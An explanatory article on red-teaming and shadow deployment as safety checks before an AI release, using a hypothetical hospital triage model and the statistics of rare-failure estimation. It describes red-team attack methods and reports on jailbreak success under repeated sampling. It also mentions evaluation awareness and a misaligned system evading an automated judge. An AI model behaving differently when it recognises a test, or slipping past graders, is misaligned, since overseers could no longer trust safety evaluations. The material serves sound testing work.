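# Red-teaming and shadow deployment as safety checks before an AI system is released

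## What red-teaming and shadow deployment are

Red-teaming and shadow deployment are two ways of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone relies on it. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for inputs or situations in which the system fails. In a shadow deployment, the system runs on an operation's real inputs alongside whoever currently makes the decisions, and its operators log its outputs without acting on them. Both checks look for divergence, which is a difference between what the system does and some reference for what it should do.

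Both terms are used loosely. NIST, the US standards institute, defines red-teaming in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as any organised attempt to find an AI system's flaws and weak points, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. President Biden's executive order on AI, as quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), was narrower because it required testers to use "adversarial methods". Without that requirement, an ordinary accuracy test would count as red-teaming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to stretching the term this way in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*. It describes red-teaming as one phase of a broader testing process and says that a legal testing requirement that confuses the two is open to almost any interpretation.

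Shadow deployment goes by several names. In medicine it is usually called a "silent trial", in which the model runs on current patients' data but clinicians do not see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms.

### A model on its way into a hospital

In a hypothetical example, a hospital is considering a new model, the candidate model, for release in its emergency department, which receives 200 patients a day. The model reads each arriving patient's age, vital signs, blood results and the triage nurse's typed note, and flags the patients a doctor should see at once. At present, a nurse decides who goes first, with help from an older points-based score.

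The developers first train the model on some of the hospital's old records and test it on records they held back. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who did need urgent care) above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The inputs come from the archive, the developers and a few clinical advisers see the outputs, and the main risk is to the privacy of the records. A good score can still be misleading. *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (Lu, Strout and colleagues, 2020) describes a stroke detector trained on images from two makes of scanner, one of them much more common in the data. The detector's negative predictions were split evenly between the two makes, but 95% of its positive predictions were for images from the more common one, so it had learned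 something about the scanners as well as about strokes. Lu and colleagues also insist on a fresh test set after each use of the old one, because further tuning against the same cases biases the result.

The red team then makes up its own inputs. It might write a triage note full of local abbreviations, leave out the blood pressure, enter a temperature in Fahrenheit, or coach an actor to describe a heart attack as indigestion. Suppose it makes 600 attempts to get a dangerously ill patient past the model and succeeds in 30. The attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, is then 5%. This rate means little without the number of attempts, because a team with more time might have found a trick that works every time. The red team and the developers see the outputs, and no patient can come to harm because the patients are fictitious. The remaining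 risks are that a list of working tricks leaks and that the work puts some strain on the testers, which is a greater concern for chatbots than for triage. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that harmful content and adversarial thinking can cause red teamers psychological damage.

Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to cover the whole system, from the first proposal to retirement, and criticize most current work for looking for flaws only in the model. In the emergency department, the team would also ask who is watching the screen at four in the morning when a flag appears, and whether the department needed a model in the first place.

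In the third step, the engineers run the candidate on the department's live data for 60 days. The inputs come from about 12,000 ordinary patients, and the outputs go to a log. In *The silent trial*, an account of one such test on infants with kidney problems, the defining conditions are prospective patients, real-time running and clinicians who cannot see the predictions. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation of a chest X-ray system in Britain's National Health Service, radiologists also did not see the outputs at the time, and reviewers went through them afterwards.

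A silent run also tests more than accuracy. In the release plan set out in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, the hospital uses it to check whether the data arrive, how long the model takes, how many values are missing and how often the model encounters a type of patient it does not support. The possible harms are again mostly to privacy, though the extra load could also slow the hospital's computers, so approval is lighter. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies typically qualify for expedited ethics review in the United States, although the review board must still decide whether the system is legally a medical device.

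In a canary release, the model affects a small share of real cases. The hospital shows the nurses its flags for, say, 10 of the 200 daily patients. The model can now hurt someone for the first time, because a false flag pushes another patient down the queue and a missing flag may reassure a nurse who would otherwise have worried. The hospital can see how nurses react to the model only at this stage, including any automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion too readily. In European air traffic control, the project plan in CORDIS's *Flight Information Exchange* similarly separates "shadow mode", in which control centres process all the live traffic data without directly affecting traffic, from a "live trial", which does affect traffic and therefore needs its own safety work.

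Full release extends the flags to all 200 patients a day, so an error can reach any of them. Testing continues after release. The atrial fibrillation plan places a randomised trial before general use, as medicine often does, and ends with surveillance for declining performance and safety events. The order of the earlier steps varies. In the orthopaedic guide, the silent stage includes adversarial stress tests with images such as scans marred by metal implants, and the hospital must document these tests before the next stage begins.

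### Inert data

A shadow deployment is safe only if its data are inert. Inert data are real inputs, live or recorded, that a system processes so that no output can reach a person, a record, a machine or an outside service. Whether data are inert depends on where the system's outputs can go, not on what the data contain. For example, a patient's blood pressure is the same number in the silent run and in the canary release, but it is inert only in the silent run because the model's answer can't get back to the department.

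Isolation can fail, but an engineer can check each path through which the model could affect care. The flag must not appear on the nurse's screen or reach the software that allocates beds. The model must not write to the patient's file, where a doctor might read its output later, and it must have no link to the paging service. Reading data can also affect care, which is less obvious. On some systems, the model's request for a blood result marks that result as "viewed", and a doctor may then assume that a colleague has dealt with it. Giving the model a copy of the data stream avoids this problem.

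Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, plans to run a live shadow trial in 2026, according to Karp and Iannotta in *Aerospace America*. An AI agent will receive live data on flights over England and issue instructions to digital aircraft in a simulated copy of the airspace. Researchers will compare its performance with that of the human controllers on duty. The flight data leave the operations room over a one-way link, so nothing can be sent back in. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* still listed the trial among the project's aims.

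Bluebird also illustrates the difference between open-loop testing, in which the system's outputs do not influence its later inputs, and closed-loop testing, in which they do. The silent run in the emergency department is open-loop because nobody acts when the model flags a patient, so the next set of vital signs is the same as it would have been without the model. Bluebird's test is closed-loop, but only within the simulation, since the agent cannot affect real aircraft. If the agent turns a digital aircraft that the human controller left on course, the digital and real aircraft follow different paths, and from then on the simulation has to supply the positions that the agent sees. The value of the test then depends on how well the simulation predicts flight paths, despite winds and climb rates that even the controllers do not know exactly.

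### Three practices that resemble shadow deployment

Replay means giving a candidate model recorded inputs from past use and studying what it would have answered. As in shadow deployment, the model's answers have no effect on the cases it sees, but the inputs are old rather than live. A hospital archive may show a blood result beside the patient's arrival, although the laboratory returned it 50 minutes later, so a careless replay gives the model a fact that nobody had at triage. A live run avoids this error because the result is not yet available. It also reflects this month's mix of patients and equipment, which is why *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* includes "prospective" in its definition of silent evaluation. Replay is faster and easier to repeat, since the hospital can put ten candidates through the same year of records in one night. *AI as an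 intervention* makes the same distinction between silent trials and off-policy evaluation, a family of methods for estimating from old records how a different way of deciding would have turned out.

A/B testing sends some cases to version A and others to version B, usually at random, and both versions act. The tester then compares the two groups' outcomes. In a shadow deployment, as SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment* explains for software teams, both models receive the same production data, but the model already in service makes every decision. The tester can therefore compare both models' answers to each case, but can observe only the consequences of the existing model's decisions. An A/B test produces just one answer per case, but it can measure whether version B leaves people better off.

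"Shadow AI" is a separate term for staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved, such as a doctor pasting a patient's history into a public chatbot. Unlike in shadow deployment, the output affects the work, and usually nobody logs it.

### Divergence from what?

A log of 12,000 flags and non-flags is useful only when compared with a reference. The reference can be the human decision, the current system, the specification (the written statement of what the model must do) or the later outcome, and these can disagree about a single patient. Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at 14:10 and the model flags him. The nurse puts him in the ordinary queue, and the old points-based score gives him a 4, where 5 means urgent, so the model disagrees with both. The specification requires a flag whenever systolic blood pressure is under 90. His is 95, so the specification neither requires a flag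 nor rules one out. At 22:00 he goes into intensive care. Judged by that outcome, the model was right, and the nurse and the old score were wrong.

The nurse's decision is available for every patient, but using it as the standard means counting the nurse's mistakes as correct. Comparison with the current system is easy and shows what would change on the day of release, but not whether the change would be an improvement. A specification gives firm answers on the cases its writers foresaw. The patient's later outcome is closest to what the hospital cares about, but it arrives late and is sometimes missing. Hiding the predictions from staff at least keeps them from influencing that outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, in which predictions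 of length of stay for 1,052 admissions were stored where no clinician could see them, then scored against the actual stays. If the doctors had seen the predictions, they might have planned discharges around them.

A red team has fewer references for judging a system's output than a shadow deployment does. When it tests a triage system with an invented patient, there is no real outcome or nurse's decision to compare with the system's answer. The red team mostly relies on the specification, or on an expert's view of what any reasonable system would do, so a vague specification weakens red-teaming more than it weakens a shadow deployment.

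### Origins

Majumdar and colleagues trace red teams to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to attack classified computer systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. AI developers took up the practice in earnest after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

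Shadow deployment has a shorter history than red-teaming. In January 2004, air traffic managers in Memphis tested a system for managing airport surface traffic in shadow mode, using live data feeds. At Dallas/Fort Worth, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) had twelve controllers "shadow control" the east tower's real traffic from a back-up tower, using new displays and with no authority over the aircraft. Software firms came to the idea when they needed to test whether their servers could handle the load. Before opening its chat service to 70 million users, Facebook (2008) ran a "dark launch", in which users' pages connected to the chat servers and simulated sending messages without showing anything on screen. Facebook's slides on the project date its start to February 2008. The same method was later used to judge the quality of a model's decisions.

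### Chosen inputs and natural inputs

The two checks differ mainly in where their inputs come from. A red team chooses inputs to cause failure, while a shadow deployment uses the inputs that arise in ordinary work. The red team's 30 successes in 600 attempts therefore show that the triage model can fail in those ways, but not how often it will fail among tomorrow's 200 patients. The silent run can be used to estimate that rate for patients like those who came. But a dangerous combination of symptoms that occurs once in 50,000 arrivals will probably not occur among the run's 12,000, whereas a tester who suspects that the model mishandles it can test it in a minute.

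Red-team inputs can look like tests. Some models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise, in a stated or detectable way, that they are being tested, and their behaviour may then be a poor guide to how they will act in use. Inputs from a real emergency department carry fewer signs of a test, but during shadow deployment patients have no reason to deceive the model because it decides nothing. Once the model is in use and patients learn that certain words bring a doctor sooner, some will use them, and 60 days of shadow deployment will not show this.

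## How much a test without failures proves

Suppose reviewers find no dangerous error among the 12,000 patients in the emergency department's 60-day silent run. The model's true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up. A short calculation shows how high the rate could be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a single case, and suppose the cases are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances on the next. The model passes a single case with probability 1 − p, and passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

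(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n cases has no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 0.3% for 1,000 cases and 3 in a million for 1 million cases. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a test of this size would have no failures at most one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

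For the emergency department, 3/12,000 is 1 in 4,000. At 200 patients a day, a model that made no dangerous errors in the silent run could still make one every 20 days. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a report cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a chatbot that had no failures in a test of 1 million messages could still fail 7,500 times a day.

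The n in the formula should count only cases where the failure could have happened. If the error is missing a critically ill patient, and only 240 of the 12,000 patients were critically ill, the bound is about 3/240, or 1 in 80.

### How large a test must be to catch a rare failure

By the same reasoning, if each case has a probability p of failure, the chance that a test of n cases will include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million cases, a test of 1 million has np = 0.1 and therefore a 9.5% chance of catching it. A test of 10 million has a 63% chance, and a 95% chance requires about 30 million cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own replay method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, writing that a simulation of 1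 million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

The combination of symptoms that occurs once in 50,000 arrivals has a 21% chance of appearing during the emergency department's silent run. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the run would have to cover 150,000 patients, which would take a little over two years.

Measuring how often a failure happens takes more cases than seeing it once. Liu and colleagues say that measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples. That many samples would contain about ten failures on average, but could contain four or sixteen by chance.

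### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, that the mix of inputs will stay the same after release, and that whoever grades the outputs recognises a failure.

Test cases are not independent when they resemble one another. Suppose a tester writes 50 requests and has a program reword each one 20 times, making 1,000 cases. If the model treats every rewording of a request alike, the test has only 50 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6% instead of 0.3%.

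A tester also cannot assume that a model that is safe on one wording of a request is safe on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings.

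A change in the mix of inputs can make the bound irrelevant. Suppose the silent run took place in summer, and in winter 2% of patients arrive with a complication that no summer patient had. If the model fails on a tenth of them, its overall failure rate in winter is at least 1 in 500, eight times the bound from the summer test. A longer summer test would only have made the hospital more confident in a bound that doesn't hold in winter. Changing the model after the test causes a similar problem, because the test covered only the old version.

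If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the grader misses every failure of one kind, no number of cases will reveal that kind. Angell and colleagues, who used a language model as the judge, warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge fails to detect. False alarms matter too when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs will raise 1,000 false alarms in a million cases, and someone has to read every flagged output to find any real failures.

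### What a successful or failed attack proves

A red team chooses its cases, so applying the rule of three to its results does not give a failure rate for ordinary use. One successful attack proves that a failure exists, and the developers can reproduce it and try to fix it. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming does not estimate how probable the failures are. A successful input may be so strange that nobody will ever type it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can also cover the wrong kind of input and miss failures that occur in practice.

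If 600 red-team attempts on the triage model had all failed, the rule of three would put the chance of success at no more than 0.5% for another attempt by the same people with the same methods and budget. Even this bound is doubtful, because the rule assumes that attempts are independent, and red teamers learn from each one. The result gives no bound for a team that writes in another language, has a month instead of a week, or uses a program to generate attacks that the first team never thought of.

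### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 9.5% after 1,000 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and 99.995% after 100,000. A tester who tried the same attack 100 times would have a 99% chance of seeing no successes.

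Angell and colleagues measured this effect on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sent each model 313 undisguised harmful requests. When each model gave only its single most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figure rose from 1% to 27% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on single answers, but Llama failed on more requests after 10,000 samples, so a test with one answer per request can't be relied on to rank models either.

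Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. With 10,000 answers to each request, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as having drawn a harmful answer, even if every answer were harmless. The low total for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on that model's answers, but some of the increase for the other models may still come from the judge's mistakes.

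The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average success rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every request works once in 10,000 tries, or that one request in 10,000 always works and the others never do. In the second case, trying 100,000 different requests will almost certainly succeed, but repeating just one of them almost certainly won't. Jones and colleagues give each request its own probability, p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculate the risk over n requests as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that this combined risk can be high even when no single request is likely to work.

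### Estimating a rate from chosen cases

Researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of testing by searching for failures and then adjusting the measured failure rate to account for the search. In stratified sampling, the simplest version, testers divide the inputs into groups, test the risky groups more heavily, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of ordinary use.

Suppose the red team finds that the triage model is more likely to fail on notes full of local abbreviations, and that 1% of patients have such notes. The hospital tests the model on 5,000 of these patients and 5,000 others, and it fails on 50 of the first group and none of the second. The estimated failure rate across all patients is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 patients would have contained about one failure, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

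But the rule of three still applies to the second group, whose failure rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000, six times the estimate for the whole hospital. The correction is therefore only as good as the testers' knowledge of where the failures are. Williams and colleagues suggest adding stratified sampling to their replays in the future.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's answers. Testers alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and give each answer a weight according to how likely the original model was to produce it. For k sampled answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

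risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here P(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, Q(xᵢ) is the altered model's, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely under the altered model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the testers would have had a 5% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

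Angell and colleagues altered each model by calculating the average difference between its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference to its activity while it wrote. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the researchers compared them with only 10,000 ordinary answers per request and left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful. This comparison could not have checked one of their published estimates, 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It estimates the risk of a given request, so a forecast for a whole deployment also depends on how often people will make that request.

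Importance sampling can miss rare failures without any sign that it has done so. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in very small models of one to four layers. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often found no inputs that triggered them and returned an estimate of zero, as it would for a model that never fails. Another method avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse, and that a method that tends to overestimate may be better for auditing catastrophic risks.

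Liu and colleagues generate many answers with the original model instead of the altered one. At intervals, a program copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure and drops some of the rest. If it makes ten copies of an answer that represented 1% of the total probability, each copy represents 0.1%. Dividing the probability this way keeps the estimate correct on average whichever answers the program copies, though poor choices make it noisier.

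Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare events without access to the model's internals. They find the worst tenth of the responses, search among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and so on, then multiply the fractions. Three of these stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations per estimate and included two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they tested for excessively long answers. However, they built the prompts by drawing at random from another model's vocabulary, and they state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

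### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use these to forecast the worst cases in a much larger deployment. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually pass a test, but is closer to failure than one with a probability of 1 in a million.

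They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a nearly straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

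Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The formula here follows *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) because the version Jones and colleagues printed has the wrong sign before b.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, with this tenfold step from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If the straight line continues, it falls by a third again with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, although no query in the test had a probability close to either figure.

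In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

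The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. So most forecasts were useful, but a minority were very far off, and a developer with a single forecast cannot tell which kind it is. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were better than those from 100. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

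These tests covered deployments of tens of thousands of queries, whereas real ones handle billions. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, and say they did not study attackers who adapt or users whose habits change.

Schwarzer and Niekum examined the sources of error in the forecast. Noise in the few highest scores makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The shape of the tail can cause errors in either direction if the true line bends. The most dangerous error occurs when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks, because the line then describes only the ordinary inputs and the forecast is too low. In their example, one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot comply with a request that it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, and a deployment of 10 billion would contain about a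 hundred.

They also tried the forecast on real user prompts labeled as toxic in a public dataset of conversations, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the worst result among another 2,050 prompts, a deployment only eight times the size of the test.

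Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They included a safeguard that let them train the model to lower a prompt's risk but not to raise it. When they removed the safeguard and kept the same split between test and deployment prompts throughout, the forecast still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%.

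## What comparing unused AI decisions with human decisions can show

The simplest way to analyse a shadow deployment's log is to count how often the AI and the human agree and then examine the cases where they differ, although this does not show how often the AI is right.

### The disagreement table

Suppose a shadow run covers 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and someone knows the right answer to each.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
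|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 900 | 40 |
| **Human wrong** | 35 | 25 |

The human was right in 940 cases and the AI in 935. Both were right in 900 cases and both were wrong in 25, so they agreed in 925.

In practice, nobody has the right answers at the start, so reviewers tend to begin with the 75 disagreements, where they will find 40 errors by the AI and 35 by the human. They will miss the 25 shared errors because the AI and the human agreed in those cases. The AI made 65 errors in all, so reviewers who counted only the 40 they found would put its error rate at 4% instead of 6.5%.

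However, the disagreements are enough to compare human and AI accuracy, because accuracy can differ only where the answers differ. The gap is 40 minus 35, or five cases in 1,000. A gap this small could easily be chance. If you tossed a fair coin 75 times, the split would be at least as uneven as 40 to 35 nearly two-thirds of the time.

The 92.5% agreement rate is also a poor guide to accuracy. Even if the hospital knew that its staff were right 94% of the time, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 86.5% to 98.5%. It would be 86.5% if the staff were right in all 75 disagreements, and 98.5% if the AI was right in 60 of them, which would account for all of the staff's mistakes. Agreement can also be high just because one answer is rare. If nurses call 2% of patients urgent, a model that calls nobody urgent agrees with them 98% of the time.

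To find shared errors, reviewers have to check some of the agreements too. A random sample of 100 of the 925 agreements would contain two or three shared errors on average. This check matters most when the developers trained the AI on past human decisions, because it may have learned the staff's mistakes.

### Blinded adjudication

Adjudication means having independent experts decide what the right answer was. In blinded adjudication, the experts see the case file and both answers without knowing which came from the AI. This keeps them from siding with a colleague or against a machine. Two experts might judge each case separately, with a third settling any disagreement. Including some cases where the AI and staff agreed keeps the experts from assuming that every file contains a mistake. They should also see only what the staff knew at the time, since a reviewer who knows that a patient died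 will find warning signs more easily.

Without adjudication, testers have only the human decision as a reference, which is weak because staff get tired and rushed, and two nurses may sort the same patient differently. If nurses agree with one another on 93% of patients, a model that agrees with them on 92.5% disagrees about as often as another nurse would. A tester who doesn't measure agreement between nurses might mistake all of these disagreements for errors by the model.

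Sometimes the human knows more than the AI. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision maker, such as a judge, who sees things that aren't in the recorded data. A triage nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while the file may contain only a pulse and a temperature. Neither the AI nor an expert who works from the file knows what the nurse saw, so the expert may mark the nurse's correct decision as wrong.

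### Outcomes that nobody observes

The later outcome would be a better reference than the human decision, but that decision often determines whether anyone observes the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

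Suppose a bank runs an AI system in shadow on 1,000 loan applications. The loan officer approves 700 of them, and 45 of those borrowers default, a rate of 6.4%. The AI would have refused 40 of the 700, of whom 12 defaulted, and approved 60 of the 300 applicants the officer refused. The bank knows whether the 40 borrowers defaulted, but it has no outcomes for the 60 extra approvals. If none of the 60 had defaulted, the AI's default rate would have been 33 in 720, or 4.6%. If all of them had, it would have been 93 in 720, or 12.9%. The bank therefore can't tell from the log whether the AI's decisions would have led to a lower default rate than the officer's.

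According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers found that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy on all applicants. The same bias affects training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on outcomes for people a human has already selected learns how likely an event is among those people, not among everyone.

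To get a single estimate instead of a range, the bank has to make assumptions about the 60. *Identification and Inference* uses two. The first is that, among applicants with the same recorded details, the officer's choice is unrelated to whether the applicant would repay. The second is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The bank can then use the results of similar applicants who got loans to estimate the missing results. The first assumption fails if the officer noticed something that is not in the file.

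Differences between decision makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies of bail decisions that relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants and a lenient judge releases 80%. If they rank defendants in roughly the same order, the lenient judge's cases show what happens after release to the 20% whom only that judge would release. But neither judge's cases provide this evidence for the 20% whom both would detain.

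Another approach is to assume that when experts consistently reject a type of case, the outcome would have been bad. This fills in the missing outcomes, but it rules out finding a mistake that all the experts share.

### Treatment that makes a correct warning look false

Even an observed outcome can mislead, because the staff may have changed it. Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without treatment. A model in a silent run flags 80 of them, along with 120 patients who would have been fine, so 40% of its warnings are correct. The doctors, who cannot see the flags, notice 40 of the 80 and treat them successfully. The log then shows 200 warnings but only 40 deteriorations among the flagged patients. As a result, only 20% of the warnings appear correct, and the model appears to have caught 40 of 60 deteriorating patients instead of 80 of 100.

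*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates the effect with a simulation based on a published model that uses health records. The researchers added treatments for some of the untreated patients whom the model had flagged, and removed the bad outcome for a share of those who would have had one. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell significantly, although the model had not changed. The simulation represents a model whose warnings staff can see. AUROC should fall less in a silent run, because the warnings prompt no treatment, but the patients doctors treat unprompted are often the ones a good model would flag.

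The bias can also run the other way. Suppose a model predicts that frail patients will die even with an operation, and surgeons stop operating on them. More of these patients die, so the model appears accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses harms of this kind. It finds that a drop after release in a model's measured ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may even be a sign that the model is helping.

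So high accuracy in a silent run does not show that a model will improve treatment. *From algorithms to action* argues that larger datasets and better algorithms cannot solve this problem, because the missing information is what would have happened under another treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes one response, "prediction under intervention", in which a model estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Researchers would ideally train such a model on data from a randomised trial. With ordinary records, they have to adjust for the reasons doctors chose each treatment.

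### Estimating a new policy's value from old decisions

If past decisions included some element of chance, testers can reweight their results to estimate how a new way of deciding would have performed. For n recorded cases, the inverse-probability-weighted estimate is

V(π) = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the recorded information about case i, aᵢ is the action the old policy took, and rᵢ is the result. The old policy's probability of taking that action is μ(aᵢ|xᵢ), and the new policy's is π(aᵢ|xᵢ). This is importance sampling again, applied to decisions instead of a model's answers. In 2013, Bottou and colleagues gave an early account of this use, with search advertising as their example.

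Suppose a bank approved a random 20% of a certain kind of applicant, and a new policy would approve all of them. Among 1,000 such applicants, the 200 who got loans earned the bank an average of £50 each. Each approval has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and each refusal has a weight of zero because the new policy would never refuse. The new policy's estimated earnings are 200 × 5 × £50/1,000, or £50 per applicant, compared with the £10 per applicant that the old policy earned.

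The estimate becomes unreliable when the old policy rarely took the action that the new policy would take. If the bank had approved only 1% of these applicants, it would have made ten loans, each with a weight of 100. A single loss of £5,000 would lower the estimate by £500 per applicant.

If the bank had approved none of them, the method would fail completely. The log would contain no approvals, every refusal would have a weight of zero, and the estimate would be £0 regardless of how much the loans would have made or lost. A human rule such as "never lend to anyone without an address" causes this problem, and adding more years of records does not fix it.

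People do not choose at random with known probabilities, so the tester has to estimate μ from the records. The estimate will be wrong if people acted on information missing from the records.

Long sequences of decisions make the weights much larger, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. If a new policy makes 20 choices in a row, each of which the old policy would have made half the time, the combined weight is about a million. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) notes that estimates of this type vary widely in complex settings.

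### How a small steering error grows

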